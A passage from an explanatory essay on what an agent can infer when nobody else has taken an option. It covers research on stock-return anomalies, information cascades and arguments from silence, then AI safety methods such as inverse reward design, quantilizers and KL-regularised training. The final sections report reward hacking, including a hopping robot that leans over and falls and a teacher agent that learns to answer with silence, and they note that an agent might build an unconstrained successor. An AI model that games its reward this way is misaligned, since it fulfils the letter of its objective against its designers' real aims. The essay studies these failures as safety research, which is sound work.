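The stock market offers better evidence of how often apparent gains are real, because researchers can track those gains after someone points them out. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a characteristic, such as a company's size or recent share-price performance, that seems to show which shares will do better than others. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

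| Period | Average return per month | Decline, comparing each predictor with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 0.582% | – |
| After those data ended but before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

A gain that was only a fluke in the original data should disappear as soon as those data end, even before publication. So flukes and similar biases can explain at most the initial 26% decline, and perhaps less, since some traders may have seen the research before it was published. McLean and Pontiff treat the further decline of 32 percentage points after publication as a minimum estimate of how much traders reduced the gain by acting on the research. That left 42% of the original gain.

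This split also bears on whether the gains were compensation for risk. If investors had avoided certain shares because they were risky, learning about the higher returns would not have changed their minds, and the returns should have persisted. Instead the returns fell, while trading in the shares increased and short selling became more concentrated in those with poor predicted returns. At least part of the gain therefore looks like a real opportunity that too few people had known about. The remaining gains were larger for predictors that relied on shares that were expensive or risky to trade, so some of them may be real but hard to collect.

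*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) estimates an even smaller illusory share. Returns fell by about 25% in the three years after the original data ended, and the study attributes half of that, or about 12 percentage points, to bias. The decline eventually reached 50%, and the other 38 points were a real fall in what investors could expect to earn.

It is less certain that publication caused the fall. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without a theory of why they would. After the original sample periods, the ratios it selected kept 51% of their returns on average, compared with 53% for predictors from published research. If ratios chosen mechanically declined about as much, publication may not be the main cause. But many of these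 ratios reflected the same ideas as published research, so traders who read that research may have reduced the ratios' returns too.

The same study contains stronger evidence for the opportunity view. When Chen and colleagues looked only at data from 1963 to 1980, the best ratios already pointed to patterns that researchers would publish years or decades later, such as poor returns at companies that invest heavily. The returns did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, so real gains were available from company accounts for decades. After 2004, they shrank to about 40% of their original size.

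Chen and colleagues also checked how the original researchers had explained 199 published predictors. The original researchers had attributed only 18% to risk and 59% to pricing mistakes, and had left the rest unexplained. The predictors attributed to risk lasted no better than the others, although they should have lasted better if investors were being paid for bearing a lasting danger.

An agent that dismissed all these gains as illusions would usually have been wrong. But researchers had tested each predictor on an average of 27 years of data, and journals had mostly accepted only those that passed, so an agent has much less reason to trust its first impression of an untested option.

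### What it would cost if everyone held back

An agent that leaves an option alone also leaves others without evidence about it. Suppose 50 people can each take an option that has a 20% chance of being good. Each person who takes it gains 2 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. The first person to take it loses 0.4 on average, so nobody should want to go first. But the other 49 would learn from the result whether to take it, and they would gain 19.6 between them on average. If all 50 wait, none of them learns whether the option is good.

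The result depends on who suffers if the option is bad. If one person's mistake makes all 50 people lose 1 each, as it might with imported rabbits, the group loses 20 on average from the same trial. The argument for experimenting is therefore strongest when the person who takes the risk also bears the loss, since the unilateralist's curse does not apply there.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) contains a model in which mistaken caution can last forever. Agents choose between a familiar action and a doubtful one that is actually better, and they share their results. If they all come to believe that the doubtful action is worse, nobody tries it, so no new evidence can correct them. If they all correctly prefer it, they keep testing it, though a long enough run of bad luck can still change their minds. Unlike the wrong cascades in the earlier example, permanent mistaken caution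 doesn't require anyone to ignore their own evidence.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated what happens when some researchers deliberately avoid approaches that others have tried. It represented a research topic as a 101-by-101 grid. Each square was a possible approach, and its height was the importance of what a researcher would discover by using it. Most of the grid was flat and worthless, but it had two hills. Simulated scientists started on the flat part and could see only the squares near them.

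In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, scientists called controls ignored where others had searched, followers preferred squares that others had already visited, and mavericks avoided those squares. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs. Ten followers never did, and 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. Mavericks did far better than either group, and adding a few of them to a group of followers seemed to make the followers more productive too. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks would be ideal in many fields.

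*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found mistakes in the program. The program treated a visited square as attractive if it was at least as good as the current one, when it should have required the square to be strictly better. A lone follower on flat ground therefore stepped onto a new square, returned to its previous one, and repeated this forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in an average of 249 steps, compared with 6,075 for the controls.

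After Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule, the mavericks no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks themselves explored 19%, more per head than the followers. So the criticism undermines the claim that mavericks inspire others, but not the claim that searching new ground is productive.

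The maverick strategy isn't always the most productive, though. In groups of more than about 30, scientists who moved like a flock of birds, staying near their neighbours but not too close, were better than mavericks at finding both peaks. The flocking scientists also had occasional insights into where the nearest peak was, which may explain part of their advantage.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected to a different feature of the original model, its implication that it would be best if every scientist were a maverick. She blamed this on implausible assumptions and built an alternative in which a community can benefit from having both explorers and scientists who develop what the explorers find. Alexander and colleagues are more doubtful because they think the value of dividing the work depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists may be unable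 to know.

The original model has a more basic limitation for an agent worried about hidden hazards, because its flat squares are worthless but harmless and a maverick who chooses badly loses only time.

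## The case for asking who had the chance to take it

On a third view, the fact that others have not taken an option has no usual meaning. The agent can learn from it only after estimating who had the chance to take the option.

### Arguments from silence

Historians have the same difficulty with arguments from silence, which infer that something didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. If a town chronicler who recorded every fire for thirty years mentions none in 1420, there probably wasn't one, but the same omission by a chronicler who wrote only about bishops is no evidence either way. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* discusses a study by Lange, who concluded that each such argument has to be judged individually and that none is more than suggestive. Lange wanted a historian and a specialist in probability to write guidelines together.

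A close relative, the argument from ignorance, infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that the textbook examples are merely weak and that other arguments of the same form are good. A drug that has caused no harm in large, careful trials is probably not toxic, but the lack of reported harm means very little if nobody has tested it. *Arguing from Ignorance* names two conditions for a good argument of this kind: an extensive search and a "closed world", which roughly means that the fact would be among the things searched if it were true.

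The philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out more detailed conditions for the common thought that gives *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) its title. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list five conditions in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. These carry over easily to the thought that somebody would have taken an option by now if it were any good.

| Condition | For a piece of news | For an uncontested option |
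|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Somebody is there to report it | Somebody else is there to take it |
| Reliable coverage | They would find out and report it | They would notice the option, and take it if it were good |
| Sufficient interval | They have had enough time | They have had enough time |
| Silence | The agent has heard nothing | The agent sees no sign of a taker |
| Receptivity | A report would have reached the agent | The agent would be able to tell if somebody had taken it |

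The last condition is easy to overlook. Travellers who pick plums leave a bare tree, but an angler can catch a few fish in a good pool without leaving a trace. A newcomer who finds the pool deserted can't tell whether others have avoided it or fished there yesterday.

Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when coverage is good enough, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, denied this when critics of the Iraq war pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction there. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was wrong. For them, the issue is whether anybody would have found and reported such weapons if they existed.

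Coverage is often thinner than people assume. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a video claiming that the volcano on Santorini erupted in about 2500 BCE, rather than between 1627 and 1600 BCE as scientists had thought. A layperson can't dismiss the video on the grounds that he would have heard about the new date, because newspapers might not report a change of opinion on such an obscure subject. Newspapers would report climate scientists abandoning the broad outlines of their theory, but not adjusting one estimate by a few hundredths of a degree. By the same reasoning, an agent can infer more from the neglect of an option that people in its field discuss constantly than from the neglect of an obscure one.

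Levy also points out that coverage depends on how the agent's surroundings work, and the agent may be wrong about them. Someone with good coverage and someone who only believes he has it may reason identically. Introspection won't reveal the difference, so the agent needs outside evidence about who was looking.

Goldberg's conditions apply to the inference "if this were dangerous, somebody would have said so" as well as to "if this were good, somebody would have taken it". In the original example, the five predecessors' abstentions raised the chance of a hazard from 10% to 52%. Suppose that, if there were a hazard, at least one of them would have posted a warning with probability 0.8, and that nobody posts warnings about safe options. If the agent has searched and found no warning, the chance of a hazard falls to 18%. But if the predecessors had no reason to post a warning, or nowhere to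 post it, the agent should stay at 52%.

### When only takers are visible

People who decline an option often leave no record of having considered it. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) gives the example of what looks like a taxi rank with nobody waiting. Taxis may come all the time, or it may not be a taxi rank. Herrera and Hörner built a model of what a rational person should conclude in such cases.

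In the model, an investment is either good or bad. People come across it at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time. Each has a private signal, must decide at once, and can see when earlier people invested. Nobody can see whether anyone else came across it and declined. But everyone knows λ and how much time has passed.

Someone who arrives before anybody has invested considers that fact along with his own signal. He invests if the signal is above a cut-off, *x*, which depends on how discouraging the lack of investment is. *F*₁(*x*) is the probability that a person's signal is at or below *x* when the investment is good, and *F*₀(*x*) is the same probability when it is bad. Signals tend to be higher for good investments, so *F*₁(*x*) is smaller than *F*₀(*x*).

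At time *s*, then, a person who arrives invests with probability 1 − *F*₁(*x*ₛ) if the investment is good and 1 − *F*₀(*x*ₛ) if it is bad. Adding up these chances over time gives the probability that nobody has invested by time *t*:

- if the investment is good, exp(−λ ∫₀ᵗ [1 − *F*₁(*x*ₛ)] d*s*)
- if the investment is bad, exp(−λ ∫₀ᵗ [1 − *F*₀(*x*ₛ)] d*s*)

The first probability falls faster, so every moment without an investment makes it less likely that the investment is good. As belief that it is good falls, the next person needs a better signal to invest. A further lack of investment is then less surprising, and so less informative.

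In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, an investment is as likely to be good as bad, and people invest if they think it more likely good than bad. Even the best signal they can get favours a good investment by only about 2.7 to 1.

| Average number of arrivals so far | Nobody has invested, if good | Nobody has invested, if bad | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
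| 2 | 36.8% | 58.0% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 39.1% | 27.2% |
| No limit | 14.3% | 38.7% | 26.9% |

Most of the fall in the chance that the investment is good comes early. By the time an average of ten people would have arrived, only about 1% of new arrivals would take even a good investment, so one more person not investing barely lowers that chance. Seeing someone invest has a much larger effect. If it happens when an average of five people would have arrived, the chance that the investment is good rises from 30% to 52%.

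The table counts arrivals because the time an option has been open matters only through the number of people who came by. If people came by a tenth as often, a wait that now brings ten of them would bring one, and the chance of a good investment would be 44% instead of 27%. An agent that knows how long an option has been open, but not how often people come by, can't tell which figure applies.

Employers seem to reason similarly about job applicants. They can see how long somebody has been out of work, but usually not which companies turned him down. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers took long CV gaps as a sign that others had rejected the applicant. The inference is reasonable if he was applying for jobs throughout, but not if he spent that time caring for a parent.

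In the example, about 14% of good investments are never taken. Herrera and Hörner show that this can happen because the signals are bounded, meaning that a person's evidence can only be so strong. Belief that the investment is good can then fall so low that even the best signal would hardly persuade anyone to invest. If signals are unbounded, somebody will eventually have evidence strong enough to outweigh any amount of silence, and a good investment is certain to be taken. So an agent should ask whether anyone who passed could have had decisive evidence. A long silence is a worse sign if one of them could have tested the option thoroughly and easily than if they could all only glance at it.

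Good options can also stay untaken in the standard cascade model, where people see every rejection. In this example, making rejections visible would raise the chance that a good investment stays untaken from 14.3% to 16.4%, and the chance that a bad one does from 38.7% to 44.5%. The average result would improve because the second effect outweighs the first. Herrera and Hörner found that this comparison reverses for some distributions of signals.

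### When the agent does not know its place in the queue

An agent that has just found an option may not know how long it has been available. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, studied a group whose members decide one at a time in a random order. Each member sees how many people have invested so far, but not how many have declined or their own place in the order. They found that people can rationally ignore a bad signal because many others have invested, but should never ignore a good signal just because nobody has invested.

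In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck work through the model with signals that are right 70% of the time, then test it in a laboratory. The investment is as likely to be good as bad, and the rewards for correctly investing and correctly declining are equal, so each person chooses whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose an agent has a good signal and sees no takers, and that everyone before it followed their own signals. If the agent is first, nobody has declined. If it is fourth, three people had bad signals, which has probability 0.3³ if the investment is good and 0.7³ if it is bad. In a group of *n*, every place is equally likely. Averaging over the places, and including the agent's own signal, gives:

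odds that the investment is good = (1 − 0.3ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

| Size of group | Odds | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.481 | 59.7% |
| 10 | 1.029 | 50.7% |
| 19 | 1.001 | 50.03% |

The chance that the investment is good approaches 50% as the group grows, but never reaches it. An agent with a good signal and no takers ahead of it must be the first person in the order with a good signal. A group has such a person whenever at least one member has a good signal, which is always more likely if the investment is good. Because the order is random, the agent's chance of being that person is 1/*n* of the chance that the group has one, whether the investment is good or bad. Being that person is therefore always evidence that the investment is good, but the evidence is weak in a large group, where somebody will almost certainly have a good signal even if the investment is bad.

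Before the agent looks at its own signal, seeing no takers lowers the chance that the investment is good from 50% to 39% in a group of three and to 30% in a group of nineteen. A single bad signal would also lower it to 30%. However large the group, seeing no takers is never stronger evidence against the investment than one bad signal, so it can never outweigh a good signal.

The absence of takers would be much worse news if the agent knew that it was last in a group of ten and that the nine others had followed their own signals. The chance that the investment is good would then be about 0.1%. If the agent doesn't know its position, the absence of takers is also evidence that it is early. An agent in a group of ten that has a good signal and sees no takers should raise its probability of being first from 10% to about 51%.

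The fifteen scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper faced a similar problem, and their reasoning went in circles, but the agent's does not. If nobody with a good signal ever went first, silence would carry no information and the agent should follow its own signal. If everyone with a good signal went first, the agent should still follow its own, because the chance of a good investment is above half. Cavatorta and colleagues prove that following the signal is the best choice whatever the others do.

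The proof relies on the equal rewards, however. Suppose a mistaken investment costs enough that the agent should invest only if it is more than 60% sure. In a group of ten, if everybody else follows their good signals, an agent with a good signal and no takers ahead of it can be only 50.7% sure, so it should hold back. If nobody else invests, its signal alone makes it 70% sure, so it should invest. The best choice again depends on what the others do, and the stable outcome is for each person with a good signal and no takers ahead to invest about 29% of the time. For a dangerous option, then, "no takers" can be a good reason to hold back even when the agent doesn't know its place in line.

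The two models imply different choices on similar evidence. In Herrera and Hörner's example, an agent whose signal favours the investment by 7 to 3 should invest only if the option has been open for less time than it usually takes about five people to come by. In the model of Guarino and colleagues, an agent with the same signal should always invest. Much of the difference comes from whether agents know how long the option has been open. They can rule out being early only if they know it has been open for a long time.

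Seeing others take an option can still mislead the group. In a group of ten, an agent who sees four investments should invest even if its own signal is bad, and so should everybody after it. The threshold is two investments in a group of three and seven in a group of nineteen.

### When others are waiting for somebody to go first

So far everyone has had to decide on the spot. If people can wait, some of those who leave an option alone may think it is good and hope that somebody else will try it first. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models people who learn from one another's choices but don't otherwise affect one another. Waiting lets them see what others do, but a later payoff is worth less to them.

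Ohio State University's lecture notes *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"* explain the model with an economy in recession. Some companies find a risky opportunity, which will succeed only if conditions have improved. Finding one is a good sign, because more companies find them when conditions are good. A company can invest now or wait a round and see how many others invest. Nobody can tell a company that is waiting from one that never had an opportunity.

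If every company with an opportunity invested at once, each would do better to wait and learn from the rest. If none did, waiting would teach them nothing, and each would do better to invest. In equilibrium each invests with a probability that makes the two choices equally attractive:

value of investing now = discount for delay × value of waiting one round and then deciding

Suppose a company that finds an opportunity is 70% sure that conditions are good. It gains 0.4 if it is right and loses 0.6 if it is wrong, so investing at once is worth 0.1 on average. A company finds an opportunity with probability 0.7 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones, and a round's delay reduces any gain or loss by 10%. Solving the equation gives these results:

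| Companies | Each one with an opportunity invests at once | Nobody ever invests, if conditions are good | Nobody ever invests, if conditions are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.6% | 32.8% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 36.0% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 38.7% | 66.6% |

If no company invests in the first round, the companies that waited become too pessimistic to invest, and since none will go first, nothing can change their minds. When conditions are good, about seventy companies in a group of a hundred have a good opportunity, yet more than a third of the time none of them ever invests.

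Adding companies doesn't help, because each becomes more willing to leave the first move to others. Chamley and Gale show that, beyond a certain point, extra players only increase the number who delay. This weakens the Times Square argument, which assumes that silence from a larger crowd is stronger evidence. If ten companies all had to decide at once, silence would be nearly 5,000 times as likely in bad conditions as in good ones. When they can wait, it is only 1.8 times as likely, and with a hundred companies, 1.7 times.

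Being able to watch one another doesn't make the companies richer. Each is indifferent between investing at once and waiting, so on average it earns the same 0.1 it would have earned if it could see nobody else. What they lose by waiting offsets what they gain from learning.

Whether an agent should suspect this kind of waiting depends on whether taking the option uses it up and on how much people lose by delaying. Herrera and Hörner show that if only one person can ever invest, nobody gains by waiting for somebody else to do so, because by then the opportunity has gone. So nobody leaves a banknote on the pavement to see whether the next person picks it up, but people may well wait for others to try a new medicine, a new crop or unfamiliar software. In a large group with the figures above, companies would stop waiting only if they lost about 64% of the gain by delaying a round. Chamley and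 Gale found that when people can react to one another very quickly, so that they lose little by waiting, the game soon ends and investment can collapse, a danger that disappears when they react slowly.

### What to estimate before updating

An agent that sees an option nobody has taken should first work out how many people actually decided whether to take it. Suppose a trader finds a vacant pitch in a busy market, and none of the town's forty other traders has taken it. She thinks a quarter of them know it is vacant, a fifth of those are free to move, and half of those would decide now instead of waiting to see how somebody else does there. By her estimates, only one of the forty traders, on average, would have made a decision about the pitch.

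Suppose the chance of a hazard again starts at 10%, and traders who do decide are as good at recognising one as the five predecessors were. If all forty had independently decided against the pitch, a hazard would be practically certain. But on the trader's estimates, the chance rises only to about 18%.

A small error in her estimates could change the decision. If a hazard would cost her five times what she stands to gain, she should leave the pitch alone when the chance of one is above 17%, so 18% is just too high. If only a fifth of the traders knew about the pitch, the chance of a hazard would be 16% and she should take it. If half knew, it would be 32%. She is also likely to want the pitch, which gives her a motive to assume that hardly anyone knew.

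So it would make sense for her to ask around. Finding one trader who knew about the pitch, was free to take it and turned it down would raise the chance of a hazard from 10% to 33%, more than the silence of all forty does. If he gave his reason, she might also learn what the hazard was. Finding a trader who had never heard of the pitch would give her no reason to avoid it, and she should then lower her estimate of how many of the others had heard of it.

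When agents can't ask, a public record can sometimes supply the answers. Herrera and Hörner mention that prominent medical journals refuse to publish company-sponsored drug trials unless the company registered them in a public database from the start. Researchers often file away disappointing results, so a reader who sees only the published successes can't tell how many trials there were. With the register, the reader can also count the unreported trials.

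## The case for caution about anything unfamiliar

The market trader had to guess how many of her rivals knew about the vacant pitch, and a small error could reverse her decision. Under the fourth position, an agent doesn't need to make that guess, because it should hold back from any option it doesn't understand, whether or not others have turned that option down. Researchers have developed this position in most detail for artificial agents, which may face dangers their designers didn't anticipate.

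### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The function doesn't penalise lava, because she didn't think of it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

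In inverse reward design, the robot treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour would serve her real aims in the environment she had in mind:

chance of writing a function ∝ exp(β × how well the resulting behaviour serves her real aims in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Since her training environment had no lava, a function that ignores lava would have served her equally well whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the robot should remain as unsure about lava as before. If the training environment had contained a shortcut through lava, a competent designer who hated lava would have penalised it, so the lack of a penalty would suggest that lava is harmless. The robot therefore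 considers its designer's exposure rather than its predecessors'.

The robot also needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each square on the way subtracts 1. The direct route crosses six squares, two of them lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. In the robot's model, a lava square might add 50 points, add nothing, or subtract 100.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
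|---|---|---|
| +50 | 114 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −100 | −186 | 10 |

The literal robot looks only at the middle row and takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot chooses the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. But it would take the same detour if the strange squares were gold, as they admit, giving "a giant pot of gold" as an example of what it would avoid.

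In the simulations, lava covered 5% of the area of the test maps and was absent from the training maps. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, because the robot then had to plan with the classifier's output.

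The worst case also depends on what the robot compares its plans with. If it compares them with staying where it is, enough uncertainty will make it stay there. In these simulations, it did best when it compared its plans with its expected behaviour in training, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also proposes planning for the worst case, but over all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the stated one. The designer has to supply that correlation in advance. If the stated reward is based on badly chosen features, it may be almost unrelated to the real aim, and then even a cautious agent will perform poorly.

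### Staying close to what people do

A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected score, however odd it is. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder alternative, the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent. The base distribution could be human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it.

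Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a share *q* of the probability, and drops the rest. It then divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1. So its own probability of taking an action, *Q*(*a*), is never more than *D*(*a*) ÷ *q*, a step that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out as a lemma. Now suppose each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), zero or more, that the score leaves out. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives:

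Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

If an agent picks from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, the expected hidden harm is at most 1 ÷ *q* times what it would be if the agent drew from the whole distribution. That limit is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%.

Suppose the scores of people's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Once in 100,000 decisions, a person does something that scores very well but causes a disaster that loses 50,000 points. The expected hidden loss from human behaviour is then 0.5 points per decision.

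| Agent | Average score | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected hidden cost, at most | Score minus cost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people (*q* = 1) | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 90 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 49.5 |
| *q* = 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Maximizer | 100 | Certain | 50,000 | −49,900 |

Mild selection improves greatly on imitation here, but strong selection is ruinous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result. A capable enough maximizer will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the reward in astronomical detail, but an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still do better than people do today.

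The difficulty is choosing *q*. An operator who lowers it sees the score rise from 95 to 99.5 to 99.95 and may see no disasters for a long time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects to quantilizers partly because lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

A quantilizer's base distribution reflects how often people take each action, so an action they almost never take gets little probability, whether they avoid it because it is dangerous or have never thought of it. In the example of the five predecessors, a person with a 0.05 chance of noticing a safe option takes it 4% of the time, and a person with a 0.5 chance of noticing a hazardous one takes it 5% of the time. A quantilizer that ranked both options in its top group would take the hazardous one slightly more often. To do better, it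 would need information about how likely people are to notice each option, which the base distribution doesn't include.

The bound also covers only a single decision. An agent with *q* = 0.1 that makes six choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to a million times more likely, so a sequence that people follow once in a million times could become certain. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to treat a whole plan as a single action, as Carey does.

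Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how good an action's hidden effects can be. Suppose people's behaviour includes some unscored harms and large unscored benefits that make up for them. A quantilizer may drop the actions with the benefits and keep the ones with the harms. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using human play as the base distribution. In one task, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks. One of them, with *q* = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including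 pinball, the only task for which the theory had offered a guarantee.

Developers of the most capable systems may not accept even a modest loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. A newer, related method has had some success in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model proposed 75 actions and a second program scored them. The system then picked one at random, giving higher-scoring actions better odds, so that a single overestimated score couldn't determine the choice. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. The better settings added 8 or 9 percentage points, but the most random setting lost most of that gain. The study calls the method a modest mitigation.

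### When the agent has only a model of people

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do, so a real agent has to learn its base distribution from examples. Similarly, developers of language models first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail in unfamiliar situations.

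The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, an agent's actions indicate that they came from the agent and not the base model. If the base model would take an action with probability *b*, an agent that always takes it incurs a penalty of ln(1/*b*), measured in nats. The penalty is infinite for an action that the base model would never take.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action. An agent required to stay close to that person's actual behaviour could never take it either. But a well-calibrated predictor that has seen nothing like the present situation can't be sure what the person would do, and might give the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent required only to stay close to the prediction could then take the action every time, with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. The more accurately the predictor represents its uncertainty, the more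 freedom the agent has to take actions the person never would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this room can be large. Whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence that depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the event and the goal, and not on how safe the demonstrator is. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so they also tested a real one.

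Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Over the whole conversation, it could diverge from Mixtral's predictions of what a teacher would write by at most 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence.

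Ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they think the agent's behavior had moved further from that of people than from that of the model of people. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. However, the harm was mild, and the experiment didn't test the theory's claim that nearly optimal policies are simple.

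Quantilizers have the same weakness. If people cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions but the learned distribution puts it at once in 1,000, an agent with *q* = 0.1 could cause it once in 100 decisions, a thousand times as often as people do.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. They didn't test this version, because nobody yet knows how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation.

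### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same suspicion to the world. Their agent has many models of how the world works, each with a probability. It takes the most probable ones until together they exceed a fraction β of its total belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best. (This β has nothing to do with the one in inverse reward design.)

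Suppose a familiar action earns 0.5, and the agent finds an uncontested option. Its first model, with 90% probability, predicts that the option will earn 1. A second, at 7%, predicts 0.6, and a third, at 3%, predicts 0. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, expects at least 0.6 and takes the option. If β is 0.98, it must also consider the third, and it leaves the option alone. An agent that averaged the three predictions by probability would expect 0.94 and take the option. Depending on β, the pessimistic agent either ignores the 3% risk or treats it as a certainty.

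An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws from its beliefs one model of the world and one of the mentor. The mentor chooses the action if, according to these models, the mentor would do better than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. They also prove that, for events within a chosen limit of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause something unprecedented, so such an event would happen only if the mentor caused it.

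Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar guarantees with a simpler agent that maximizes its average expected reward. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −*L* is possible. If it sees a chance *f* of getting −*L* from now on, its expected reward is at most:

(1 − *f*) × 1 − *f* × *L*

The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below, which must happen once *f* reaches 2 ÷ (*L* + 1). A suspicion of 0.2% is enough when *L* is 1,000, and 0.0002% is enough when *L* is 1,000,000.

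The suspicion comes from the agent's starting beliefs, which cover every world that a computer program can describe and favour short programs. Some of these worlds are exactly like the real one until a certain event first happens, and then give a reward of −*L* forever. Experience can't rule them out because the event hasn't happened yet, so the agent can guard against a hidden hazard without anticipating a particular harm. The agent is most suspicious of events with short descriptions, and each extra bit of description doubles the *L* needed for the guarantee.

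The mentor only has to avoid causing danger, not recognise every danger. But the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so Ebtekar and Cohen accept that it will give up some harmless actions. It may also be unable to achieve things that none of its mentors can, and it might build a successor without the same constraints.

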